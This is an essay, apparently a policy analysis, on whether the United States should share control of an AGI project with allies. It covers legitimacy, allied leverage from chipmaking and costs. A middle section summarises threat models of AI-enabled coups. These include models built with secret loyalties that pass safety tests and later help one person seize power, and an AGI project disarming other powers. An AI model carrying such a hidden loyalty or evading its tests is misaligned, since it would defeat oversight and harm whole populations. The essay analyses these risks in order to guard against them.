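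The other main objection is about democracy. *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* (2012), a note in the Harvard Law Review, describes the worry that international bodies can restrict Americans' freedom although Americans have little control over them. If a Dutch or Korean governor voted to delay a useful medical AI, American voters could not remove that governor as they could a president. Giving the United States a majority of the votes on ordinary questions would answer part of this objection, but the objection would still apply to major decisions, where the allies' votes would matter most.

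The same note points out that countries sometimes need a common body to solve problems none can solve alone. The United States depends on allied chipmaking machines, and a flaw in widely used software threatens American hospitals as well as British ones. Britain's testers can also find weaknesses that American officials miss, at no cost to American taxpayers. These benefits justify sharing test results and giving allies a voice, but only the supply of chips and machines gives Washington much reason to offer them a vote.

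American companies also need foreign customers to trust them. After the June order, the French politician Bruno Retailleau warned that a country that relied on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight". The European Commission had already proposed measures to build up Europe's own chips, cloud services and AI, and Canada had published a strategy with similar aims. Rozenshtein thinks fear of damaging confidence in the American AI industry was one reason the government wanted to settle with Anthropic quickly.

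This commercial argument may persuade people in Congress who care little about allied influence. A promise of notice before a cut-off would cost taxpayers almost nothing and leave every decision to the United States, while making American models easier to sell. Congress could exempt emergencies, as long as the allies received an explanation within a few days. A similar argument for a veto would be harder to find, because a foreign customer wants a reliable service and does not usually expect to decide how the supplier builds its next product.

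## Legitimacy for non-Americans and a check on American power

A US-led project might give allies advance notice to keep its foreign customers, but two other arguments would justify giving them a larger role. The democratic argument is that people outside the United States have a right to take part in decisions about AGI because those decisions could affect them. This applies to far more people than those in allied countries. The protective argument is that allied governments could stop an American leader from using AGI to seize power, which would require giving allies powers that such a leader could not simply ignore.

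### Two principles for deciding who gets a say

A group cannot decide by vote who its members are, because someone must first decide who may vote. Political theorists call this the boundary problem and have two main principles for dealing with it.

The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. In *Democratically Binding*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin (2011) defends a broad version, which includes everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. This breadth avoids circularity, since nobody can tell whom a decision will affect until it has been made. In an ideal world, Goodin would therefore let everyone vote on everything. He thinks including too many people would do no harm, because those with no stake would vote at random. But he accepts that a worldwide electorate may be politically impossible,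 and perhaps undesirable while people care so little about strangers.

National borders used to be a better guide to whom a government affected. In a chapter of Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), Goodin gives the example of Japan before American warships arrived in the 1850s. If nothing its rulers did reached beyond the islands, only the islanders would have had a claim to vote. Governments now constantly affect distant people, for example through trade and war, and they apply some of their laws, such as those against terrorism and counterfeiting, to foreigners abroad.

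The all-subjected principle is narrower, because it gives a say only to people whom a government coerces. Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, bases it on personal autonomy. He argues that coercion, whether by force or the threat of punishment, always subjects one person to another's will, so a democratic state may coerce people only if they can take part, as free equals, in deciding how it uses that power. Border guards use force against foreigners as well as citizens, so he concludes that foreigners should help decide a country's border policy. One state could still decide alone if everyone, including foreigners, had agreed to let it.

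### What the principles imply for AGI

Under the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, a US-led AGI project would have to answer to nearly everyone alive. AGI, as Forethought defines it, could do a bookkeeper's work more cheaply than any bookkeeper, so its release could put a bookkeeper in Nairobi out of work as easily as one in Munich. Germany's alliance with the United States gives the bookkeeper in Munich no stronger claim to a say under this principle, and the one in Nairobi may have less to live on after losing her job.

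The principle also covers people who do not exist yet. Goodin argues that democracies must protect future people, for example through a commissioner who speaks for them, and that today's voters have no right to bind later ones. A project that permanently fixed an AGI's values would bind later voters even if every living adult had approved. MacAskill's plan reduces this problem by making the first treaty temporary.

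The all-subjected principle covers fewer decisions, as the table shows.

| What the project or the US government does | Affects foreigners | Coerces foreigners |
|---|---|---|
| Releases a model that replaces bookkeepers | Yes | No |
| Refuses to sell a model abroad | Yes | Disputed |
| Punishes countries that train models above a limit | Yes | Yes |
| Uses a model to attack another country's computers | Yes | Yes |

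The second row is disputed because the political theorist David Miller distinguishes coercion from prevention and argues that a state that keeps migrants out only prevents them from doing one particular thing. Abizadeh's *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion* (2010) replies to him. If Miller is right, the order of June 2026 did not coerce British hospitals that lost access to Fable, since they remained free to use other models.

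MacAskill's plan involves coercion, because it would cut off AI trade with any country that trained a model above the limit. Nine governments would make and enforce a rule for the whole world. On Abizadeh's view, all the other countries should help make that rule, or at least agree that the nine may make it.

### Replies from the American side

Defenders of American control can reply that governments may act for their own citizens. Americans elect the US government and pay for it, and American companies built the models. Wellman, in *The Democratic Case for Open Borders*, asks whether coercion has to be under the democratic control of everyone it affects, and considers what rights the citizens of a legitimate state have. The defenders' reply is convincing for decisions about how the United States spends its money or uses AI at home. It is less convincing for rules that the United States enforces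 on other countries, because looking after its own citizens does not give a government authority over anyone else's.

Another reply is that being affected by a decision does not create a right to vote on it. *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle* cites an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick in which four men propose to the same woman. Her answer matters greatly to all of them, but the decision is hers alone, and none of them should get a vote on it. Goodin can accept this, because his principle covers only matters that people should settle by voting. AGI also differs from the marriage case in that the rejected men can still run their own lives, whereas people under the control of a hostile superintelligence could not.

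*Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* would limit Abizadeh's principle to people whom a state coerces involuntarily and indefinitely. A tourist who breaks an American traffic law has no claim to vote, since she chose to come and will soon leave. But a worldwide limit on AI training would probably meet even this stricter test, because nobody could avoid it by moving and it might have no end date.

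The last reply is that outsiders need good treatment more than votes. MacAskill's plan offers them profits, cheap access and a promise to respect their sovereignty. If these terms were fair to everyone, outsiders might have no reasonable complaint. Abizadeh calls this standard the liberal test of justice and thinks it is not enough for democracy, because an enlightened autocrat's laws could also pass it. Goodin allows "equivalent protections" in place of a vote, but he has in mind people who cannot vote, such as future generations, and not people who can, such as Kenyans.

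Compensation would also be hard to enforce. The countries paying it would have an AGI and the outsiders would not, so the members could stop the payments and abandon the promise about sovereignty whenever they chose. Britain, a close ally, could not get an exemption from the June order, and Kenya would have even less chance of enforcing a promise.

### Is a club of nine more legitimate than one country?

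MacAskill concedes in Forethought's plan that his group of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust" to most of the world's population, but defends it on the grounds that nothing broader may be feasible. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people, and the nine founders together have about 9 per cent.

MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, argue that leaving out 91 per cent of humanity matters less than it seems. They want the people in charge of AGI to hold a wide range of moral views, and they measure progress towards this in powers of ten. Going from one ruler to 100 million voters multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while going from the coalition's voters to all of humanity multiplies it by only about ten. They add that neither arrangement would represent most of the beings whose interests matter morally, because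 most are animals, digital minds or not yet born.

But the eight allies add very little by the same measure. Adding them to the United States would slightly more than double the number of people represented, while then adding the rest of the world would multiply that total by almost 11. MacAskill and Hadshar's argument is good evidence that a democracy, rather than a dictator, should control AGI, but it gives little reason for that democracy to share control with eight others unless the allies make a dictatorship less likely.

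Voting power per person would also be very uneven within the club. MacAskill and Hadshar oppose giving each country one vote because about 100 small countries would then have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Yet if the eight allies split their 15 per cent equally, an American would have about ten times as much voting power as a Japanese citizen, and a New Zealander about 23 times as much. Tännsjö's *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregative Model of Democracy* describes dividing influence among affected people either equally or in proportion to what they have at stake. MacAskill's shares instead follow investment and bargaining power.

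Goodin gives a more hopeful reason to begin with a small club. In *Global democracy* (2010), he points out that national democracies began, long before everyone could vote, with reforms that limited the ruler's arbitrary power and made the ruler answer to a small group, which later grew. He thinks once such a group exists, it almost always expands and almost never shrinks. On this view, making Washington answer to eight allies would be a useful first step, even though it leaves out most of humanity.

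The history of allied rights gives mixed support for this. Intelsat took in new members, and the United States lost its majority. But Britain was the only country with a right of consent over the atomic bomb, and it lost that right within five years. New members would also dilute the votes of existing ones. Goodin's 2024 chapter describes how middle-class Britons who gained the vote in 1832 then wanted to preserve institutions they had once attacked. Japan or the Netherlands might be just as reluctant to let India in.

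A club could leave outsiders worse off than American control would. If the United States ran AGI alone, India could still look to Dutch and Japanese suppliers for help building an alternative. Under MacAskill's plan, those suppliers would have promised to sell only to countries in good standing. Ryan objects that outsiders would have no part in writing a closed coalition's rules. The suppliers' promise would also make those rules harder for outsiders to refuse.

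The club is therefore somewhat more legitimate than the United States alone, but mostly for the allies' own citizens. This makes the democratic argument awkward for the allies to use. If a German minister told the United States that Germans deserved a vote because AGI would affect them, Kenya could make the same request to Germany, and the minister would have no good answer.

Goodin suggests a compromise that might help. Foreigners would get a vote only on the kinds of law that regularly affect them, much as federal systems divide powers. For example, countries outside the club could vote on the training limit and the penalties for breaking it, but not on which company builds the AGI. MacAskill's plan does not give them this vote.

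### How a small group could use AI to seize power

The protective argument starts from the danger that someone could use AGI to take over a government. The main study of this danger is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought. They point out that anyone who wants to seize power has always needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and police officers, and that these people can refuse. Advanced AI could make their cooperation unnecessary, even in an established democracy. The report describes three ways this might happen:

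- A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader.
- The head of an AI project could build in a secret loyalty, so that systems passed every safety test and later helped that person take over.
- A few people could keep the best models for themselves and use them to plan, develop weapons, hack and persuade far better than anyone who might resist.

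The report recommends setting rules against such uses, auditing for secret loyalties, and sharing the best systems with several independent groups. It also recommends that governments buy AI for critical functions from more than one supplier.

Allies could help against all of these dangers, but their votes would be useful mainly against the first. MacAskill's list of major decisions includes limits on the AGI's values, so allies could refuse to approve a system loyal to one person. Votes would be less useful against a secret loyalty, because an executive planning one would not submit it for approval. The best defence against that would be allied specialists who could examine the model and its training, which requires more access than a board seat provides. To prevent a small group from keeping the best models for itself, several governments would need to be able to use them too.

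MacAskill and Hadshar warn that if AI improved itself quickly enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. They imagine it automating nearly the whole economy, building an army and disarming every other power. Its governing board would then be the most important political body in the world. They admit this is speculative, but if it is even fairly likely, it matters a great deal whether one leader controls the board or several do.

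### Would allied leaders refuse?

MacAskill gives two reasons to expect a coalition of democracies to resist dictatorship. Each member would fear losing power to the others, so it would demand checks when the project was set up. And few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so most of the people with a veto would be inclined to use it to block an attempt at dictatorship.

MacAskill and Hadshar also cite a survey of 24 countries, in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join an AGI project, the figure was 31 per cent. This supports choosing democracies, but 31 per cent could still be enough to elect a leader with authoritarian aims when several parties split the vote.

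They calculate that if each leader has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to make the project autocratic, the chance that four leaders all want to is 0.16 per cent, so requiring all four to agree makes that outcome less likely.

The same method works for MacAskill's nine founders. Suppose each leader independently has a 10 per cent chance of backing a power grab, which needs the support of the American president and at least five of the eight partners. The chance that five or more partners agree is about 0.043 per cent. Multiplying this by the president's 10 per cent gives about 1 in 23,000, compared with 1 in 10 if the president could act alone.

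This result depends heavily on its assumptions. The table changes one at a time.

| Assumption | Chance that the power grab goes ahead |
|---|---|
| The president decides alone | 1 in 10 |
| Five of eight partners must agree, and each decides independently | 1 in 23,000 |
| Partners face a shared political crisis | 1 in 38 |
| Each partner gives in to American pressure half the time | 1 in 28 |
| The United States has a 1 per cent chance of seizing the project by force | 1 in 960 |
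| The United States can certainly seize the data centres | 1 in 10 |

The third row assumes that one year in ten is a crisis year, in which each leader has a 55 per cent chance of backing the power grab. The chance is 5 per cent in other years, so the average for each leader is still 10 per cent. A reader of MacAskill and Hadshar's essay had a similar worry, that the same movement could win elections in several member countries at once, because people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their political opponents at home. The reader wanted institutions that could survive several failures at the same time.

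The fourth row may be the most realistic. An allied leader who did not want a dictatorship could still go along with one for fear of losing American protection. Japan, South Korea and Germany depend on American forces today. Churchill approved the use of the atomic bomb after little more than a discussion of wording. An ally might also persuade itself that a president's request was a temporary emergency measure.

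The last two rows show why physical control matters more than the number of votes. If force has even a 1 per cent chance of working, it becomes by far the easiest way to take over, and adding a tenth or eleventh partner would make almost no difference. MacAskill proposes split keys and kill switches for this reason, but neither is sure to work against a government that controls the buildings.

### One project or several companies

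All of this assumes one joint project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which Hadshar wrote with Davidson, argues that merging the Western projects would itself concentrate power. A single project would have more resources than any company has now. It would have no competitors with the skill and motive to expose its misconduct, so it could more easily hide a secret loyalty. It would also lose the commercial pressure to sell its best models widely, so the rest of the world would have weaker AI. Because there is only one president, a single project would probably work more closely with the White House than several companies could.

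The paper tentatively concludes that a single project would do more harm than good, but stresses that this is very uncertain. Hadshar's later essay with MacAskill favors a government-led international project. The two positions are compatible because the essay considers only what would be desirable if the first AGI project might become a world government, and does not weigh other risks.

Supporters of a single project reply that it could reduce dangerous racing, because Western companies would no longer cut corners to beat each other. The paper accepts this, but argues that regulation could also slow companies down and that companies sometimes compete to be safer. A single project might also widen the American lead over China, leaving more time for caution, unless China merged its own projects in response.

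A second reply is that a single project would be easier to secure because it would have fewer systems to protect and more government help. But it would also be a more valuable target, and a large enough one could have as many staff and buildings to protect as several companies. According to the paper, there is no reason in principle why the US government could not secure several projects.

Supporters can also argue that a joint project would have built-in checks, including the allies' votes. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that these would last. Companies check one another because they need to do so to survive, whereas a project's leaders can reverse its internal rules. They ask what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its checks. Allied votes are open to the same objection unless the allies can enforce them, and the table above shows how much depends on whether they can.

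Several companies would not necessarily be safer than a single project. Suppose each of three companies has a 10 per cent chance of having a leader who tries to seize power. The chance that at least one tries is about 27 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single project. If an attempt from inside the single project always succeeded, three companies would be safer only if rival companies and the government could stop about two thirds of attempts. They might manage this if the rivals had models of similar strength, but probably not if one company was far ahead.

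Abizadeh's article discusses an older form of the same argument. Liberals have long feared a world tyranny more than a local one, because victims of a local tyranny can flee abroad and other countries can press for change. A joint project of nine democracies would leave few strong democracies outside it. If one person gained control of the project, the countries best placed to resist would already have given up training frontier models.

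Some designs fall between these extremes. Hadshar and Davidson suggest a central project that may only train and safety-test the basic models. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Alternatively, several companies could keep developing their own models but would need a central body's approval to train a much more capable one. Allies could sit on that body. This would give them a say over the most dangerous step without requiring companies to merge or data centres to move abroad, although under American law their votes might only be advisory.

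### Courts and Congress as an alternative

Many Americans would say that their own institutions already provide the checks the allies offer. Congress can withhold funding, hold hearings and pass laws, and courts can order officials to stop. Unlike allied governments, these institutions have authority inside the United States, where the companies and most of the machines are, and American officials are used to obeying them.

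In 2026, Anthropic's court victory over the Department of War showed that judges will act against the government in a dispute over AI, but the June export controls ended before any court or Congress had dealt with them. Courts and Congress are poorly suited to responding to a power grab with AGI, which might take days or weeks.

Courts and Congress also depend on marshals, soldiers and civil servants to carry out their decisions, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's main warning is that AI could replace these people. An ally with a working kill switch could use it without needing any American to obey. The president can dismiss many American officials, but he could not dismiss an allied leader.

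Domestic checks are least useful when the victims are foreigners. American courts recognise few constitutional rights for foreigners outside the country, and members of Congress answer only to American voters. If a president used AGI to control other countries and shared the profits at home, Congress might approve. Allies would have a much stronger motive to object, at least if they were among the targets.

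The opposite is true of an abuse inside the United States. If a president used the project's models to spy on political opponents, allied governments would probably hesitate to shut the project down over what Washington called a domestic matter, particularly if their own hospitals and armed forces relied on it. American judges and legislators would have the clearer duty to act, and allied testers could help them by reporting what the models were doing. For that, Congress would need to let the testers send findings to its committees without going through the White House.

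## What allies could demand and whether they would accept a junior role

Washington has little reason to give allied officials votes or seats unless it gains something by doing so or loses something by refusing. The allies' best bargaining assets are the machines, materials and memory used to make AI chips. A credible plan to build AGI without the United States would also give them leverage, but no ally has one.

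### What each ally supplies

Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that chipmakers need to print the finest patterns on advanced chips. The German company Zeiss supplies the optics. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, point out that the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon spent billions of dollars trying to develop EUV machines of their own and failed. The laser alone has 457,329 parts.

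South Korea leads in high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to an AI processor. Japan makes chip materials, wafers and production equipment. Britain has no comparable place in the hardware supply chain, so it mainly offers researchers and AISI's testing.

| Ally | Main contribution | How soon the US could replace it | What using it as a threat could cost the ally |
|---|---|---|---|
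| Netherlands | EUV machines and their maintenance | Probably not within ten years | American parts that ASML needs |
| Germany | Optics for those machines | Probably not within ten years | American military protection, and harm to ASML |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Partly within a few years, because the American firm Micron also makes it | Protection against North Korea, and its chipmakers' largest customers |
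| Japan | Materials, wafers and production equipment | Some within a few years, some much later | Protection against China |
| Britain | Researchers and model testing | Testing within a year or two, researchers more slowly | Early warning of what new models can do |

The replacement times are rough guesses, because the United States has never had to replace any of these suppliers.

A Dutch embargo on EUV machines would take a while to hurt chip production. If chip factories planned to add 20 per cent to their stock of machines in a year and ASML delivered none, they would end the year with about 17 per cent fewer than planned, but their existing machines would keep making chips. Refusing to maintain those machines would do damage sooner. A Korean embargo on memory could stop the production of many new AI chips as soon as memory stocks ran out, though Korean suppliers would be easier to replace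 than ASML.

The Dutch would also have trouble targeting the United States with an embargo. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, so the Netherlands would have to cut off Taiwan, which would leave European buyers short of chips too. Negele and colleagues mention a refusal to service TSMC's machines only as an extreme scenario and do not recommend it.

Washington could retaliate quickly. ASML depends on its American laser division, Cymer, and American export rules also cover many foreign products made with American technology. Brookings expects that even a carefully presented allied AI effort could lead Washington to put conditions on chip sales and cloud contracts, or to use its security relationships to discourage members. Europe relies on the United States for defence, cloud services and energy, so Negele and colleagues describe the result as a kind of mutual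 deterrence. But the risks are unequal, since a chip shortage would slow an American AGI project, while losing American protection could threaten South Korea's survival.

The allies would struggle to act together because each European government controls its own exports. The Dutch government would have to approve an embargo and would probably face the worst of the American response, even if the whole EU benefited.

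### MacAskill's list of threats

In Forethought's plan, MacAskill lists threats that allies could make if the United States refused to share control of AGI. Besides withholding chips and chipmaking machines from the United States, they could supply them to China. Washington would probably fear this more than an embargo. But the Netherlands stopped selling EUV machines to China under American pressure, and reversing that policy would turn a dispute with the United States into a break. Japan and South Korea would also strengthen a neighbour they fear by supplying China.

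The allies could forbid their citizens to work on American AI projects. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a memo published at Oxford by Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But many of those countries are not American allies, and a government has little power over a citizen who has settled in California. Some researchers would take American citizenship rather than leave.

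The EU, with about 440 million consumers, could make the strongest threat to close its market to American AI. American companies need foreign customers to help pay for ever larger training runs. But a full ban would cut European hospitals and companies off from American AI, as the June order did, and for longer. Attaching conditions to market access would be more credible, as the EU did when it gave Switzerland partial access to its single market only in return for accepting the free movement of people.

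MacAskill also mentions hoarding chips for use only in a joint project. The Oxford memo counts about 79,000 advanced chips in the G7 countries other than the United States in October 2025, against 1,079,000 in the United States. The count must be incomplete, since OpenAI alone expected to have more than a million by the end of that year, but the gap is large. Washington could also block further sales.

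The list of threats even includes cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and war. MacAskill accepts that many of these threats look unlikely now, but argues that governments would behave differently if they thought they were about to lose all their power. That may be true of some countries, but it is hard to imagine Japan or Germany attacking the United States, which defends them, especially once it was close to AGI.

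MacAskill's argument that the threats need not be very credible works for small requests, such as advance notice of a cut-off. It is much less convincing for a veto over a model's release, which Washington would consider a large concession.

### The price of going it alone

The remaining threat on MacAskill's list is to build a rival AGI. Days after the June order, Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, argued in *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) that allies need a frontier model of their own, whatever it costs, if two assumptions hold: the best AI systems will give their owners a decisive advantage, and no ally can rely on Washington for access to them. He estimates that such a model would cost about $500 billion over four years.

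| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to voters, industries and regions that might oppose the project | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Computing power until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| American AI agents for coding in the first 18 months | $3 billion |

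The items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. Leicht stresses that the figures are guesses, and at least one looks too high. He budgets $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but at his top rate of $8 million a year they would cost less than $5 billion over four years. The difference hardly affects the total, because chips and data centres make up more than half of it.

The project would need about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips and 5 to 6 gigawatts of power. The five gigafactories in the EU's original plan would have had about 500,000 chips in total. Still, the project's cost of $125 billion a year is only about 0.6 per cent of the EU's economic output, and less than a fifth of what five American technology companies expected to invest in 2026. Europe could borrow the money if its governments agreed.

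Leicht would run the project like a private AI company, with highly paid leaders making the technical decisions. Each government would appoint a senior official, whom he calls a "project czar", to deal with the company. The governments would own most of it at first, as governments once did with the aircraft maker Airbus. Members could not withdraw their money early, a rule meant to stop them from leaving when Washington offers them something better.

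The core members would be the EU, Canada and Australia. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they have ties to the United States and need its protection. Washington could also tempt Britain away with data centres and an exemption from export controls. The allies least likely to take part are therefore those with the best access to American AI and much of the memory and materials the project would want.

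Even an independent project would depend on American chips. Leicht therefore proposes a "coercion shield", in which the project's members would withhold EUV machines and other supplies from American industry if Washington stopped chip sales to the project. He hopes Nvidia, which needs those supplies and has influence at the White House, would then lobby for sales to continue. He admits this would be a very risky bet.

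The shield would also use up the allies' main source of leverage. The Netherlands could threaten ASML's deliveries to win votes in an American project or to protect a European one, but it could hardly do both. In an earlier essay, *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, Leicht recommended using such bottlenecks to secure a share of AI-driven growth and some influence over the leading powers, which would be much safer.

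The project would have to hire most of its engineers from American companies, partly for the methods they would bring. Leicht expects this to get harder as the companies divide their research into compartments. The project would also need American AI agents to write code until it had built its own. If everything went well, it might release a frontier model within about two years of its launch.

He does not expect any of this to happen, and says some readers will take the essay as proof that it could not. The plan is therefore a poor threat, but it shows roughly what independence would cost. Under MacAskill's plan, allied founders would pay an average of about $21 billion each for a small share of an American-led project. Many governments would accept weak terms at that price rather than fund their part of a $500 billion gamble on independence.

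### Could allies do it more cheaply?

The Oxford memo, whose 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio, is more optimistic. It proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", meaning countries with substantial AI resources other than the United States and China. The members would pool computing power, researchers and specialised data to train frontier models. They would share the results, and no member would need a foreign government's permission to use them.

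In their memo, Abecassis and colleagues compare the partnership with three alternatives. Countries that import closed models can lose access to them. Those that adopt open models, whose weights anyone can download, fall behind the frontier, and might fall further behind if governments restricted their release for security reasons. National companies are expensive and duplicate each other's work. The partnership is the only option they rate well on all three of performance, sovereignty and cost.

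The memo's budget is far smaller than Leicht's. It projects that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and the leading computing cluster $20.6 billion, and says the partnership would have to keep investing as the frontier moved. Most of the difference arises because Leicht also counts the experiments behind each model, the coding agents that speed up research and several years of salaries. His approach is closer to how frontier companies spend their money.

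According to the memo, the partnership would not have to match American spending, because the Chinese company DeepSeek and France's Mistral came close to the frontier for less. But coming close may not be enough. Negele and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that Europe's best models were 6 to 12 months behind, and that lag could grow once AI does much of the work of improving AI. Mistral also expected revenue of only $60 million for 2025, while OpenAI's annualised revenue that June was $10 billion.

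Leicht is especially critical of a "fast-follower", a company that deliberately stays a few months behind the frontier. If the United States keeps its best models secret, the follower cannot study them and falls further behind. If Washington sells them freely, an ally would do better to buy them. This argument leaves out a middle case, in which American models are usually available but Washington sometimes cuts them off. A weaker local model would then be a useful backup.

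How much an ally should spend on independence depends on the gap between the best models and the cheap alternatives. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues, 2026) calls this gap the "frontier premium". If progress is fast and the premium is large, Washington will have the motive and the means to restrict access. The paper recommends that allies find a position in the supply chain that would make the United States reluctant to cut them off, since this would help in almost every scenario and cost much less than building a rival.

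Negele and colleagues think AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier, and conclude that Europe is unprepared. The EU's AI Office began with a budget of €46 million, less than half of AISI's initial £100 million, though the Office covers many more people and can regulate. They mainly recommend that the president of the European Commission order a report on preparing for AGI. A report would be a modest first step, but Europe would need enough experts of its own to judge what an American offer was worth.

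### Access or independence in 2026

Britain has mainly sought closer access. It asked for an exemption from the June order and worked to keep AISI's early testing. Its Sovereign AI Unit has up to £500 million and invests like a venture capital firm, according to the Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge. The unit's investments include Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of Google DeepMind. Such investing may be good industrial policy, but it does not give Britain a frontier model that Washington could not cut off.

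Japan has joined the American Genesis Mission and is also developing its own models for robots and industry through Noetra, a venture with 44 investors. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, so it too depends on American export policy. South Korea funds domestic groups competing to build national models. By a count its science ministry cites, South Korea produced eight notable models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China.

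France and the EU want access now while they work towards independence. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* reports that President Macron asked for wider access to Mythos because Europe needed it to defend its infrastructure, while Europe was investing in its own computing centres. The EU joined Pax Silica in late June, after France had at first opposed the move. A month later the European Commission invited bids for up to seven gigafactories, with up to €10 billion in public money, about 2 per cent of Leicht's budget.

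Canada's government has spoken most openly about independence. On 29 October it promised to invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, a Toronto AI company in which Nvidia is also investing. Cohere must keep its headquarters in Canada and spend at least C$1.7 billion on computing infrastructure there by 2030. Prime Minister Mark Carney argued in *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) that sovereignty now depends on being able to "build, adopt, and govern AI on our own terms".

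The next day Canada and the EU launched an Alliance for the Future. According to *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), Canada has joined Europe's supercomputing programme, and its researchers will be able to use JUPITER, a German machine with about 24,000 AI chips. So two of Leicht's three core members are already working together, though on a very small scale. In their joint statement (European Council, 2026), they present the alliance as a complement to their other partnerships, which does not rule out working with the United States.

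Britain and Canada also have a direct partnership on AI security, which they renewed on 13 October (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2026), two days after the report that the White House had dropped its request about AISI.

None of these governments is spending enough to build a frontier model, so for now they all have a junior role. They would probably accept one formally too if they could keep their national projects, which MacAskill's plan might not allow. Noetra's cluster could reach his training limit of 10<sup>27</sup> operations in about 14 months if each chip did 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, and Rubin chips should be faster. Japan would then need the project's permission to train its largest models. It might get permission for a robotics model, but South Korea would have more trouble getting it for a general-purpose one.

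A demand for exclusive loyalty could also put allies off. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, which treats Pax Silica as incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter apparently targeted a rival Chinese organisation, and it is unclear whether anyone sent it. But the wording could also cover an AI partnership between Europe and Japan.

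Some governments may care more about using models than building them. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. A country that takes this approach has little need for a vote on training, but it does need assurance that it won't lose access to the models it relies on.

### What allies should ask for

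An ally can enforce a right only if it has a penalty it would be willing to use. Nobody would believe a Dutch threat to stop ASML's exports because Washington had given two days' notice instead of 90. The table therefore pairs small demands with small penalties.

| Demand | Feasibility | What would help enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before a cut-off | High | An American statute, and hosting benefits that end if access ends |
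| Testing before release | High | Laws that make testing a condition of sale in allied countries |
| Reserved compute | Medium | Chips and a working model in the ally's territory |
| A share of profits | Medium | Shares the ally owns, and a treaty limiting American tax on them |
| Votes on major decisions | Low | Supplies of chips or machines that arrive in stages |
| A veto | Very low | Physical control over training or use |

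Advance notice of a cut-off is the easiest demand to win, because it leaves the decision with Washington. An ally could ask for 90 days' notice, except in emergencies. *Allies and partners* (Scott and Pan 2026), an Atlantic Council paper published 11 days before the June order, urged the United States to give allies better assurances that their AI services would continue in a crisis. An ally that gives an American data centre operator tax relief could also write into the contract that the relief ends if Washington cuts off the ally's access. The operator would then have a reason to lobby against a cut-off, much as Leicht hopes Nvidia would.

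Pre-release testing already happens in Britain, and Parliament could make it a legal right by requiring companies to give AISI, say, three weeks with each new frontier model before selling it there. A company might respond by launching late in Britain or not at all, but this would be less likely if the EU and Japan had the same rule and accepted AISI's results. Scott and Pan want Britain and the United States to share their test results with other countries, which would make such a rule easier to run. Washington could still tell companies not to cooperate, as it did in September, but obeying would then cost them sales.

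Reserved compute would protect an ally from a cut-off only if the chips and the model were both on its territory. For security reasons, the United States would probably refuse to send the weights of its newest model abroad. It might agree to send a model one generation older, which would be less valuable to a thief. If the United States then cut off access to the newest model, the ally's hospitals and tax offices could keep using the older one.

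Allies can already get a share of the profits by buying stock. A guaranteed share without payment would be much harder to obtain, because Congress would be giving away money that could have gone to American taxpayers or investors. A limit on American taxes might be a more realistic request, especially from an ally promising to supply chips or machines. A later Congress could override the treaty, so the ally should not count on the income for essential spending.

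Votes would need a stronger form of enforcement. Suppose the Netherlands and Japan promise the project enough chipmaking machines for four years, delivered in yearly batches. If Washington ignores a vote in the second year, they hold back the third batch until it complies. This threat is more believable than a sudden embargo because everyone agreed to it in advance and the damage is limited. It works only while the project needs new machines. An AGI might eventually help American engineers design a replacement for ASML's machines, so allies would have to use their votes early, on matters such as the limits on the AGI's values.

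The United States is very unlikely to grant each ally an individual veto. It is slightly more likely to accept a collective veto over one or two subjects. For example, the allies could ask that nobody train the AGI to be loyal to a single person without the consent of six founding members. A president would find this embarrassing to refuse. Enforcing the veto would take allied inspectors and chips that need allied keys, like those Belfield describes, and the United States might still find a way around the keys. An ally should therefore keep its own researchers and computing projects even if it gets a veto. Britain got back into American nuclear work in 1958 because it had its own weapons programme.
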